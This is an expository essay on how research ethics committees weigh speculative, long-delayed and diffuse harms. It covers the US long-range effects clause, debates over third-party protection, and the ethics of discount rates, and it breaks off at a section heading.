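# Discounting speculative and long-delayed risks in the ethical review of research

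## What research review weighs and which harms are in dispute

Researchers who want to run a study on people usually need a committee's approval first. Part of the committee's job is to judge whether the study's risks are reasonable in relation to its expected benefits, which is called a risk-benefit assessment. Most of the harms it considers are near-term, such as a reaction to a drug, a painful procedure, or a leaked medical record. But a study might also carry a tiny chance of a disaster decades later, a danger whose likelihood nobody knows how to estimate, or a loss spread so thinly over a population that hardly anyone would notice their share. The question is whether such harms should count for less than nearer and better documented ones, or should not count at all.

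A committee that ignores speculative or long-delayed harms can approve work that hurts people who never agreed to the risk, some of them not yet born, but one that takes every imaginable harm at face value can block useful research because of a guess. The usual reasons for giving these harms less weight are that they come late, that the evidence for them is thin, and that the loss is spread out. All three often apply to the same harm, so people easily treat a good argument for one reason as an argument for all three.

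### What an institutional review board does

In the United States the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee. The American rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), apply to research on human subjects that participating federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. A "human subject" is, roughly, a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information or biological samples. This definition excludes many people whom a study may harm, such as a subject's husband, a laboratory's neighbours or a child born thirty years from now. Third parties are people whom research puts at risk although they neither take part in it nor consent to the risk.

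Current federal regulations (eCFR) require an IRB to have at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in science, at least one who works mainly outside it, and at least one with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and approval normally takes a majority of the members present at a meeting. Officials of the institution may block a study the board has approved, but they may not authorize one without the board's approval.

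To approve a study, an IRB must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. The IRB weighs only the risks that the research adds, so a trial of two dangerous treatments that patients would have received anyway can count as low risk. The same paragraph contains the long-range effects clause, under which IRBs should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

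### Judgement and arithmetic

American research review rests on the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that a national commission issued in 1979 and that the Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission noticed that people who speak of a "small risk" often fail to make clear whether they mean an unlikely harm or a mild one. An assessment needs the probability and magnitude of both harms and benefits. The commission wrote, "Only on rare occasions will quantitative techniques be available," and called the talk of "balancing" risks and benefits metaphorical. It asked reviewers to follow a systematic and explicit procedure and to check an investigator's estimates of probability against known facts and other studies.

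Four decades later, *Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2021), a chapter on the regulation of health research, goes further and argues that pursuing objectivity here is futile. Participants differ in whether a leaked medical record would horrify them or barely bother them, and in whether an interview about past trauma distresses or relieves them. Risks and benefits often have no common scale, as when a study carries a risk of physical injury but offers a psychological benefit, and the people who bear the risks are mostly not the future patients who will benefit. Wording alone can change a choice. In one experiment that the chapter cites, people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Eighteen per cent chose radiation when told that 68 per cent of surgical patients were alive after a year, but 44 per cent did when told the equivalent fact that 32 per cent had died.

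Ethicists have devised procedures for weighing risks and benefits more systematically. In component analysis, the most influential of these, reviewers assess each procedure in a study separately. If a procedure might help the participant, experts must be uncertain whether it is better or worse than standard care. If it serves only to produce knowledge, its risks must be reasonable in relation to that knowledge. Under a rival method, the net risks test, reviewers consider how far the risks to the participant exceed the benefits to the participant, and this net risk must not be "excessive". According to the chapter, reviewers still have to decide what "reasonable" and "excessive" mean. Few committees use formal methods, and different committees often judge identical situations differently.

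This argument is good when applied to values but weaker when applied to probabilities. People can reasonably disagree about how bad a leaked record would be, but the rate at which a procedure injures participants doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, even if nobody yet knows whether it is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A number that combines the probability of a harm with its size is therefore still useful.

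That number is the expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a procedure injures one participant in 1,000 and a study will enrol 2,000, the expected harm is two injuries. When several outcomes are possible, the expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. It is an average over many imagined repetitions of the study, so it may not equal any result a single run could produce.

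Boards seldom calculate expected harm, and neither the commission's report nor the federal approval criteria require them to. But expected harm is a useful baseline for identifying discounting, which means giving a harm or benefit less weight than its size and probability alone would give it. Without some notion of full weight, one could not tell whether a board had discounted anything. A board can discount a harm without using numbers, for example by accepting a long-delayed harm that it would reject if it would occur next year.

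### Harm from the work and harm from the findings

Process-related risks come from carrying out the research, and outcome-related risks come from what people later do with the results.

Infection challenge studies clearly illustrate process-related risk. Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine, and the volunteers may pass the infection on. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, strict isolation and good biosafety can bring the danger to third parties close to zero, though isolation is a considerable burden on the participants. Psychiatric studies can raise a similar worry because patients who stop their medication for a trial may become more likely to hurt someone.

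Outcome-related harm can occur without an accident. In AHRECS's *What's at risk?* (2018), research ethics consultants Gary Allen and Mark Israel give several examples. A study of pupils' results in poor districts may stigmatise the children and their schools. Research on the informal earnings of marginalised people may help a government pursue them for tax. In "dual-use" research, soldiers or terrorists can also use a technique developed for peaceful purposes.

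One project can involve both kinds of harm. Researchers took blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, to look for a genetic link to type 2 diabetes. They then used the samples, without the members' informed consent, to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. Tribe members objected that the schizophrenia and inbreeding studies could stigmatise them and that the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the Grand Canyon. The researchers wronged the donors by using their blood in this way, and the findings could also harm people who had given no blood. The researchers' institution eventually paid compensation and apologised.

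Ethics review treats risks and benefits to third parties unevenly. *Risk-Benefit Analysis* notes that most ethics codes and regulations mention risks to participants only, although some explicitly count benefits to others. The European Union's regulation on clinical trials is an exception, since it refers to "foreseeable risks and inconveniences" without specifying whose. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* describes the dispute that results from this omission. Some writers doubt that IRBs should consider third parties at all, while others hold that the ordinary duty not to cause harm covers any risk to them that reviewers can identify and prevent.

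The practice of leaving outcome-related harm out of research review is older and more deliberate. *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, from PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, attributes it to academic freedom and to an assumption that scientific review will weed out bad work. That assumption is shaky because scientific review can catch a false finding that would mislead people, but may not stop a dual-use technique, which is dangerous because it works.

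### Four things that "remote" can mean

People often call a harm remote without saying in what sense. They may mean that it is improbable, that its probability is poorly known, that it lies far in the future, or that it is spread over many people. A harm can have any one of these properties without the others.

Low probability is the simplest of these properties. Suppose that a study includes a routine biopsy, and that records of a million such biopsies show serious bleeding in one patient out of 10,000. The harm is improbable, but the estimate is well supported, the bleeding would start the same day, and it would happen to one identifiable person who had signed a consent form. Low probability is also the only one of these properties that expected harm already takes into account. A reviewer who multiplies by one in 10,000 and then reduces the result further because the harm is "so unlikely"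 has counted the same fact twice, unless there is a separate argument for the second reduction.

A speculative harm is one for which no one can give a well-supported probability, because the evidence is indirect or missing. In an early drug trial, for example, healthy volunteers take rising doses so that researchers can find the highest one that people tolerate. Before the first dose, reviewers may have little beyond animal studies to go on, and the chance of a severe reaction might be one in 10,000 or one in 20. The harm is speculative even though it could be immediate and affect a known person, such as a volunteer who reacts within an hour of the dose. Reviewers need evidence to call such a harm unlikely, and a lack of evidence that it is likely is not enough.

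In one case of delayed harm, doctors used a virus to carry a working gene into ten patients with SCID-X1, an inherited failure of the immune system. The treatment gave nine of them a functioning immune system, but three years later two of the ten developed leukaemia because the inserted material had disrupted their own DNA. Ebbesen and Pedersen (2007), in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, presented the case, based on a 2003 report in *Science*, to Danish doctors and biologists in interviews. Ten patients are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent, but even 3 per cent is a serious risk of cancer. Someone reviewing a repeat of the treatment would face a harm that was delayed by years but was not improbable and was concentrated in the patients treated.

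A diffuse harm falls on many people, each of whom bears a small loss or a small chance of loss. Allen and Israel mention that research on how coastal residents see rising sea levels can lower the value of the land around them. Every owner may then lose a little, perhaps soon after publication, and such a loss is not very unlikely. In the trade press, Stacey Kusterbeck describes a related problem with algorithms trained on images of people, which can put members of a group at risk even though they took no part in the project.

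A diffuse risk of death is easy to mistake for an improbable harm, even when some deaths are practically certain. Suppose that a field experiment releases a pollutant that gives each of 100,000 neighbours an independent one in 10,000 chance of dying. Each neighbour's risk is tiny, but about ten of them are expected to die, and the chance that none will is less than one in 20,000.

These properties tend to occur together because most health research is short and tightly controlled, so earlier results provide little evidence about rare or long-term dangers. Rarity and delay are therefore two of the reasons a probability stays poorly known, but they are separate from that uncertainty. Longer follow-up can turn a speculative late harm into a well-measured one. An argument from thin evidence then no longer applies, while an argument from delay, if there is a good one, is unaffected.

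### Full weight, less weight, no weight

Once someone has raised a harm, a board can give it full weight by counting all of the expected harm, give it reduced weight by counting a fraction, or exclude it. For late harms, economists usually derive the fraction from a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which later effects lose weight.

Excluding a harm has the same effect on the board's decision as giving it a weight of zero. But a reviewer who assigns a zero has considered the harm and judged that it should not matter, while one who excludes it never has to ask how large or likely it is, so no estimate gets made. Someone else can still weigh an excluded harm, however. The 1979 commission divided the work roughly this way. Investigators and their institutions were to consider the risks and benefits of particular projects, while "members of the larger society" were to recognise the longer-term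 risks and benefits of research in general.

Allen and Israel also favour a division of labour, for practical reasons. They argue that ethics committees are unlikely to have the expertise to recognise dual-use work, and that simply widening the committees' remit could make them more averse to risk and distract them from the welfare of participants. They want researchers to carry the primary responsibility for wider harms and institutions to equip them for it. This argument supports having someone other than the committee weigh those harms, but it doesn't justify giving them less weight, and it fails if nobody else weighs them.

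An invented case illustrates what each treatment does. A study is expected to save 5 lives in 10 years' time, but it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths in 50 years' time. The expected harm is 10 deaths, the same as for the polluted neighbours, although this study will almost certainly cause none.

In practice, reviewers rarely see cases in which benefit and harm are both measured in lives and each has a number attached. The case also doesn't specify what evidence supports the 1 in 10,000 figure, who the 100,000 people are, or whether they would die from the work itself or from something others did with its findings.

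## The US rule that leaves long-range effects out

Federal regulations exclude one large group of remote harms from the "research risks" that American boards should assess. The paragraph on weighing risks and benefits, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), describes this group as "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Its only example is "the possible effects of the research on public policy".

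The Department of Health and Human Services wrote that sentence into its final rule of January 1981 (HHS, 1981). SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a set of recommendations from the department's advisory committee on human research protections, reproduces it, changing only "for example" to "e.g.", and the current regulations have the same wording.

In effect, the clause gives these harms a weight of zero. The invented study would save 5 lives but carries a small chance of 100,000 deaths. If those deaths would come from a weapon that somebody built with the findings, a board that follows the clause would count the 5 lives saved and leave out the expected harm of 10 deaths. It would do the same if the chance of disaster were one in ten and the expected harm 10,000 deaths.

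If the deaths instead came from a germ that escaped from the laboratory, the clause would not apply, because they would not result from applying knowledge. They might still not count, because the approval test concerns "risks to subjects" and almost none of the 100,000 would be subjects. American review therefore has one limit on considering harms from findings and another on considering harms to outsiders, and writers who attack or defend one often have the other in mind as well.

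Under the rule, whether an effect comes from applying the knowledge gained in the research matters more than how long it takes to appear. The two cases of leukaemia after gene therapy took three years to appear, yet a board reviewing a repeat of that treatment would have to count leukaemia as a risk, because the treatment itself caused it. The rule doesn't define "long-range", so it is unclear how soon an application must follow the research to avoid that label.

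Readers also disagree about how much the clause covers. In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to mean that IRBs may ignore every outcome-related risk, even to the participants themselves. SACHRP reads it more narrowly and wants boards to consider the stigma that published results can bring on a community. In the Havasupai case, SACHRP's reading would have a board consider the harm that the schizophrenia and inbreeding findings could do to the tribe's reputation, which Hausman's reading would let it ignore.

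### How the sentence got into the rule

The department's 1975 rule had no such exclusion. It required a board to decide whether the benefit to the subject and the importance of the knowledge together outweighed the risks to the subject. The exclusion came from a 1978 report on IRBs by the National Commission, which also wrote the Belmont Report. In its commentary, the commission advised boards not to treat the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research as research risks, and gave the example of effects on public policy "affecting a segment of the population".

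HHS included the commission's approval requirements in a proposed rule in 1979. Roughly 500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and more than a third of them wrote about those requirements. A few found the exclusion unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others supported it. The department kept it, turning what had been commentary into law, but dropped the words "affecting a segment of the population". The commission's example concerned policies affecting a particular group, whereas the example in the final rule covers any effect on policy, whoever is affected.

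The department's reply to the comments doesn't quite match the rule it was explaining. In the reply, HHS advised boards to consider only risks and benefits "that may result from the conduct of the research", and not its possible long-range effects on public policy. That would exclude such effects from both the risks and the benefits. The rule itself, which is what boards apply, excludes them only as "research risks". Boards must still weigh "the importance of the knowledge" against the risks, with no limit on how far ahead that importance may lie.

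It is not certain why regulators wanted the exclusion. In its reply, the department gave no argument for it and remarked only that the public had been confused and that it had clarified its intent. The legal scholar Robert Schwartz, in *Institutional Review of Medical Research* (1983), suggested that the dispute over research on race and IQ lay behind it. In the 1970s scientists were arguing bitterly over whether genes explained differences in average test scores between racial groups, and some people thought that nobody should study the question because of what politicians might do with the answer. The phrase about a segment of the population fits this explanation well, but it is Schwartz's inference, and the drafters did not put it on record. The department was also cutting back what boards did in several other places, which could also explain the exclusion. In the same rule, HHS exempted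 most survey, interview and observational research from review and withdrew a proposed duty to judge whether a study's methods were appropriate.

If Schwartz was right, the clause has a respectable purpose. A committee that can stop a study because its findings might change the law for the worse is close to being a censor, and voters and legislators can still argue about a finding after publication. But this defence works only for harm that comes about through public debate. It doesn't justify excluding the harm from a laboratory technique that a small group could use to make a weapon without persuading anyone, and the clause excludes both kinds.

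### Counting society's benefits but not its harms

Schwartz mainly objected that the clause treats benefits and harms unevenly. When a board weighs the importance of the knowledge, it counts the good that research may do for society, but the clause forbids it to count the harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads through the air may help engineers design safer hospitals in fifteen years, and by then it may also help someone spread a virus on purpose. Both effects are late and uncertain, and both depend on what other people decide to do, but the board may count only the safer hospitals.

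Hausman reads the rule in a way that makes this seem less odd. The rule refers to the "importance" of the knowledge rather than its benefits, so on his reading a board presumes that knowledge is good, and that more important knowledge is better, without forecasting benefits to society. He doubts that the drafters thought this was always true, since people might be better off if physicists had never learned to make nuclear weapons. He takes it to be a working assumption that keeps a hard job manageable for a committee that is not supposed to make science policy.

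The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary study, because most research probably does more good than harm and the board has no specific reason to expect otherwise. But that average already includes the harms, and it is a poor guide to an unusual study for which somebody has given a specific reason to expect misuse. The clause would change a board's decision only in such cases, yet it lets no evidence overturn the assumption.

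In the working paper *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research*, Barke (2005), a policy scholar at Georgia Tech, argues that boards tacitly follow a "sanguinity principle". They endorse research although its benefits are uncertain, treat the advance of science as a good in itself, and put the burden of proof on anyone who denies that a project will add to knowledge. With risks to subjects, however, they take precautions even against unproven harms. Boards therefore guard against uncertain harms to participants and give uncertain gains for science the benefit of the doubt, while the clause excludes uncertain harms to society from the findings.

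The evidence for the principle is indirect. Barke cites interviews in which members of some boards said they did not assess scientific merit at all, while on other boards scientists deferred to colleagues from the relevant discipline. He also cites a survey in which nearly all boards considered benefits, but in an ad hoc way. We would expect this from boards that assume research is worthwhile, but busy boards that leave the matter to funders' peer reviewers would behave in much the same way. Barke is also inconsistent about the law. He describes benefits to society as "supposedly off limits" because of the clause, but later notes that the clause limits long-range risks without similarly limiting long-range benefits. The later reading is better, but if a specialist can read the clause both ways, committee members presumably can too.

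A board that ignores the applications of research, both harmful and beneficial, also can't fully judge the quality of a study. Barke gives the example of a study of how the body responds to a sports drink. Researchers might have good physiological reasons to recruit only men, but the manufacturer would be unlikely to sell the drink only to men. Whether the design is good enough depends on how people will use the result.

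Review boards could treat harms and benefits alike by counting long-range effects on both sides or on neither. The department's 1981 reply pointed towards neither, but that would rule out much research that almost everyone accepts. Healthy volunteers in an early drug trial get no medical benefit from it, and the trial is worth its risks only because a drug may help patients years later. If those patients don't count, no risk to the volunteers is reasonable. Boards therefore have to count late and uncertain benefits. To be consistent, they would also have to count late and uncertain harms, unless they have some other reason to leave those out.

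European law requires reviewers of animal experiments to weigh distant benefits openly. Under Directive 2010/63/EU, they must judge whether the expected outcome of a project justifies the animals' suffering and "may ultimately benefit human beings, animals or the environment". Eggel and Grimm (2018), in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, point out that these words, taken literally, exclude almost nothing, since nobody can be sure that an experiment will not contribute to some benefit in 500 years. Guidance documents and published scoring schemes are stricter, and give more weight to benefits that are likely and come soon. One scheme, a three-dimensional grid known as Bateson's cube, sets the likelihood of a benefit alongside its size and the harm to the animals. A Dutch version requires reviewers to reject a project whose chance of success is too low, whatever its other strengths.

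That Dutch rule discounts benefits in the full sense, because it goes beyond expected value. Suppose one project has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 10,000 lives and another has an even chance of saving 10. The expected benefits are 100 lives and 5 lives, but a reviewer who requires at least a 1 in 20 chance of success would reject the first project and might approve the second. The American practice of counting remote benefits but not remote harms from the findings is therefore not inevitable.

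Eggel and Grimm think the European approach is a mistake, because reviewers can't predict the benefits of research. They cite an analysis of two approved drugs. Ipilimumab, for cancer, drew mainly on 433 publications over 46 years, and ivacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, on 355 over 47 years. Nobody who reviewed one of the early projects could have named the drug it would contribute to. Eggel and Grimm want reviewers to value knowledge as a scientific outcome instead, and to judge the benefits to society afterwards.

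This is a good argument against precise forecasts, but it applies equally to harms. A dangerous application may also depend on hundreds of papers over several decades, and no reviewer of an early one could foresee it. If reviewers may give credit for benefits that nobody can trace in advance, because research as a whole tends to produce them, they also need to make some allowance for harms. Judging effects afterwards is also less attractive for harms than for benefits, because a committee can correct its undue pessimism about a cure when the cure arrives but can't withdraw a lethal technique whose risks it underestimated.

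An even-handed rule may not change much if committees lack the information to apply it. In *Approved Ambiguities*, Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025) examined 44 applications for animal research, a random tenth of the eligible first-time applications that Sweden's six regional committees decided in 2020. Two of the researchers independently scored each application against the legal requirements. Information about harm to the animals, the benefit of the project and efforts to spare animals was often insufficient or missing, partly because of the design of the online form. The sample is small, and the scores depend on the team's interpretation of the law. Still, these committees had an explicit duty to weigh harm against benefit, and the harms were immediate ones to laboratory animals. Applicants are unlikely to find it easier to describe harms to strangers decades later.

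### Whether the board is the right body

The other reason for leaving wider harms out is that an IRB may be the wrong committee to consider them, however much they matter. David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006, in *Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research*, that IRBs should protect third parties, because the general duty to avoid causing harm extends beyond the people who signed a consent form. But according to Hausman, they thought boards could ignore risks to people whom the research does not directly affect.

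Hausman's article replies to them, but begins by strengthening their case. Many questions about third parties closely resemble questions that a board already asks. A board that has to work out whether a live-virus vaccine could make a volunteer ill will learn much of what it needs to judge whether the volunteer could infect a spouse. Federal rules already require boards to consider the fetus in research on pregnant women. Boards also see proposals early, when there is still time to change them.

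Hausman also sets aside one common objection to their view. A board that considers third parties might have to ask whether to exclude parents from risky studies, or whether curing a sick prisoner could lead to more crime after his release. It might even prefer poor volunteers to rich ones because their families would lose less income if they died. Hausman agrees that these questions are disquieting but points out that any body that protected third parties would face them. General rules could deal with most of them, such as one to ignore harms that result from improving a participant's health.

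The case he finds hardest is a real one, in which an IRB at the University of Wisconsin had to decide whether to allow doctors to transplant a monkey's liver into a patient who was dying of liver failure and had no human liver available. The doctors expected the patient's body to reject the organ but hoped it would keep the patient alive until a human liver was found. The patient had little to lose, but the organ might carry a new infectious disease into the human population. The probability was low, but the harm could have been catastrophic. The board followed the rules and considered only the patient, but it felt able to do so only after being assured that others knew about the danger.

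Hausman nonetheless concludes that protecting third parties is not a job for IRBs, and he gives four reasons. One is that the job requires a general policy on which risks researchers may impose on the public, and thousands of separate boards cannot coordinate their decisions or refer a question to a legislature. This is true, but Hausman's own argument that general rules would make the task feasible weakens it as an objection. A national body could write the rules and boards could apply them, which is how boards protect participants now.

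He also argues that limiting review to research on human subjects draws the line in the wrong place. Research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can endanger the public too, and IRBs never review it. Boards would either have to review all of that work, which would overwhelm them, or cover only part of the problem while another body covered the rest, which would duplicate effort. This is a strong argument against making IRBs the only safeguard. But partial protection is better than none, and effort would be duplicated only if the other body existed.

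Hausman also worries that boards with two groups to protect may protect participants less well. Resnik and Sharp had already noticed this conflict. For instance, a board might insist on isolating infected volunteers for longer to keep their neighbours safe. Hausman offers no evidence on how often this would happen.

Hausman's remaining argument is about consent. A participant usually knows about a risk, agrees to it and may get something in return, whereas a neighbour who catches an infection from a participant had no say and got nothing. He therefore thinks risks to third parties need stricter standards, and fears that a single committee would apply the same standard to both groups. He may be right about committees. But if the standards for third parties should be stricter, a harm to a third party should weigh at least as much as the same harm to a volunteer, and it's hard to justify giving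 it no weight.

Hausman thinks the case against IRBs is even stronger for harms from findings. Boards belong to particular institutions and don't represent the people whom a finding may help or hurt. Whether a study used human subjects also has no bearing on whether its results are dangerous. Since nobody can ask every affected person for consent, he wants those people to have a say through representative institutions. A committee of professors with one outside member gives them little say.

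None of this means that the excluded harms matter less. Hausman writes that third-party harms are serious enough to warrant protection, and that there is a serious need for suitable institutions, which do not yet exist. He disagrees with Resnik and Sharp about who should decide. A board can refer a harm to a better-placed body without discounting it, as the Wisconsin board tried to do, although telling other people about a danger does not amount to having them review it. If no such body exists, the harm gets no weight anywhere in the system.

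### Where advisers and other countries draw the line

In 2022 the US advisory committee SACHRP moved closer to Resnik and Sharp's position on harm from the research itself, recommending that IRBs identify and try to minimise more-than-minimal risks to people outside a study. It noted that the regulations don't forbid this and that many boards already do it. Its examples of people at risk include partners of men in trials of experimental drugs and visitors to a building where researchers are testing recycled waste water. It also cited the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed men with syphilis without treating them. From 1975 the government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

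The committee kept the clause for harm from findings and called it a useful boundary. It proposed a test of causal proximity, meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. In one of its examples, a board reviewing a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders should consider whether the study could stigmatise the boys' families, but not whether the results might lead officials to put such families under surveillance or force them into boot camps. Likewise, for a study of a cluster of teenage suicides, the board should consider stigma but not the possibility that insurers will refuse the families life insurance.

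SACHRP justifies the boundary by describing the excluded effects as speculative and often highly contingent, but its test depends on how many steps lie between the study and the harm, not on how good the evidence is. The committee accepts that a harm can be "highly probable but causally remote", and it would exclude even serious and common harms of that kind. For example, if there were good evidence that insurers routinely refused cover to families in published suicide studies, the refusal would no longer be speculative, but it would still be excluded. A board that wanted to exclude only speculative harms would have to ask how good the evidence for each harm was.

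The recommendation also covers only "living individuals", which excludes anyone not yet born when the board meets, such as a grandchild born thirty years later. Yet the committee mentions that changes to the human genome may affect a participant's offspring, and it cites the Tuskegee children and grandchildren as proof that duties extend beyond the subjects. SACHRP is also only an advisory committee, so it can't change the regulations.

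Other countries give their committees a wider task. According to the Canadian research agencies' 2018 joint policy, which SACHRP quotes, some research may present risks that extend beyond the individual to the interests of communities and societies. The 2018 version of the Australian national statement goes further for animal-to-human transplants, requiring committees to consider unknown risks to public safety, including risks to people who take no part in the research and the possibility of catastrophic harm from a new infection. An Australian committee would have had to weigh the danger that the Wisconsin board set aside. The Australian passage doesn't contradict the American clause on applied knowledge, because infection is a harm from the research itself. But it does suggest that an ethics committee can be asked to consider a harm that is both speculative and enormous.

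*Dealing with the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* (Fleischman and colleagues, 2011) recommended that a national advisory group, rather than local boards, consider the effects of findings. It would be a standing, independent group, accountable to the public, with a range of relevant expertise. This would meet several of Hausman's objections, since the group could consider research with or without human subjects and give every board the same guidance. It would still need a way to learn about the studies that matter. Local boards read each protocol before the work starts, but members who believe that long-range effects are outside their responsibility have little reason to refer a worrying one to the group.

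## Lower weight because the harm comes late

A board or national group that took on long-range harms would have to decide how much a death 50 years away should count against one next year. With a yearly discount rate of r, economists multiply the size of an effect by a discount factor, which for an effect t years away is

1/(1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, an effect 10 years away keeps about 74 per cent of its weight and one 50 years away keeps about 23 per cent. At a rate of zero, both keep their full weight.

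The invented study would save 5 lives in 10 years' time and has an expected harm of 10 deaths in 50 years' time. Discounting both at the same rate gives these totals:

| Yearly rate | Lives saved, after discounting | Expected deaths, after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 1.5% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 3% | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 7% | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The harm is twice the benefit and comes 40 years later, so the discounted totals match at an annual discount rate of about 1.75 per cent, which halves an effect's weight over 40 years. A board that compared the totals would reject the study at any lower rate and approve it at any higher one. The choice of rate can therefore decide a review even when everyone agrees on the probability and the number of deaths.

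### What goes into a discount rate

Many official rates start from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, but Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the formula does not appear in his 1928 paper on saving.

The first term, δ (delta), is the rate at which wellbeing itself loses weight with delay. It covers pure time preference, which means giving an effect less weight only because it comes later, and some economists also include the chance of human extinction. In the second term, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η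 is 2.

The second term is a reason to discount money. With growth of 2 per cent a year, people will be about 2.7 times as rich in 50 years, and losing £1,000 will hurt them less than it would hurt us. But a rich person who dies at 30 loses as many years as a poor one. Growing wealth is therefore no direct reason to discount deaths, so δ is the only remaining term that could justify doing so.

The British Treasury drew this distinction for health. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, explain that the Treasury's general discount rate of 3.5 per cent consisted of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growing wealth and 1 per cent for catastrophic risk. Health had a separate rate of 1.5 per cent, on the argument that the allowance for growing wealth did not apply to it. A board would approve the invented study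 at the general rate and reject it at the health rate.

Freeman and Groom want to abolish the health rate and have officials convert health effects into money year by year, then discount the money like any other. They don't claim that deaths matter less as incomes rise. If the money value of health rises by 2 per cent a year, they note, the result is almost the same as under the health rate. A board that used the general rate but ignored the rising value would discount deaths far more than they intend.

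### Preferring the present

Pure time preference is the only reason for discounting that depends on delay alone. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He may have been less sure in private. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another piece in which he wrote that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as space, and that the present value of its eventual cooling was "almost nothing".

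The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected pure time preference too, in his own work and later with the economist Tyler Cowen. In one argument, they compare time with space. A death doesn't matter less because it happens a thousand miles away, so it is hard to see why it should matter less because it happens in fifty years. The political philosopher Simon Caney similarly appeals to impartiality, arguing that when someone was born, like their race or gender, has no bearing on what they need or deserve.

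Sandman and Liliemark (2023) give a medical example in *Should Severity Assessments in Healthcare Priority Setting be Risk- and Time-Sensitive?* One woman has a condition that will kill her within a month. Another, who is 20 years younger, has a genetic condition that will kill her just as quickly when she reaches the first woman's current age. They find no rational reason to regard the earlier death as worse.

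Surveys give some support to both sides. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd (2021) re-examines in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, 64 per cent of respondents thought a death from pollution in 100 years would be as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saved 100 lives now, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent. As Frederick pointed out, respondents may have doubted that the later benefits would arrive, and the question may have led them to think that future lives ought to count for less. Even if the answers are taken at face value, a rate of 1.2 per cent would lead a board to reject the invented study.

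Lloyd is one of the few philosophers who defend pure time preference. He imagines a person in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and another that will kill 6,000 in 70 years. Many people he has asked would disarm the first. He thinks nearness in time creates a special obligation, as friendship does. People alive now and people alive next week share nearly the same moral burdens because they can influence almost all the same future events, whereas people living 70 years from now can do nothing about the decades in between.

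This is a real difference, but it isn't clear why it should make anyone's death count for more. Lloyd accepts that his argument doesn't cover beings who have no moral duties, which presumably include newborn babies. The argument would then have the odd result of giving a reason to discount a future danger to parents but not the same danger to their babies.

Lloyd also rejects the constant rate in the standard formula. However low the rate is, one life today eventually outweighs a billion later ones, after about 700 years at 3 per cent and about 4,200 years at 0.5 per cent. Lloyd finds that extremely implausible however far in the future the later lives are. He wants the weight to fall at first and then level off above zero, because we have some duty to save people whenever they live. The drawback is that priorities can reverse merely because time passes. A board might rank a large, distant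 harm above a smaller, earlier one today, then reverse the order once the earlier harm was imminent, although nobody had learned anything new. If Lloyd is right, distant harms may get less weight, but not zero, which is the weight the American clause gives to long-range effects of the findings.

Kinship is a more familiar special tie. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss Andreas Mogensen's argument that the present generation may care more about the next one because its members are our children, while later generations are more distant relatives. Mogensen concedes that the argument ultimately depends on distance in the family tree, which only roughly follows distance in time. Kinship also supports little discounting of a disaster 50 years away, because anyone over 50 when it strikes is already alive, and most of the other victims would be children or grandchildren of people now living.

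Special ties are also a better reason to help someone than to endanger someone else. A parent may save her own child instead of two strangers, but she may not get medicine for the child by a method that poisons two strangers. According to Lloyd, most people who share his view also think that delay weakens the duty not to inflict harm, and some think it weakens that duty more than the duty to save. He leaves open whether delay should reduce both duties equally. The answer matters for research review because a board that approves a dangerous study authorises work that may kill people in the future, rather than merely failing to rescue them.

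Other defenders of discounting worry about what a zero rate would demand of people now. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019) argues that there will almost certainly be vastly more future people than present ones, so if all of them counted fully, trivial gains to each could outweigh large and certain losses to the living. Parfit and Cowen replied to this worry that if morality can require only so much sacrifice of one generation, we should state that limit and not pretend that later people matter less. A discount rate is the wrong place for the limit because it also shrinks harms that we could avoid with almost no sacrifice. Rejecting the invented study would mean losing 5 lives, which is a real sacrifice but far smaller than impoverishing a generation for the sake of its descendants.

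### Richer descendants and invested money

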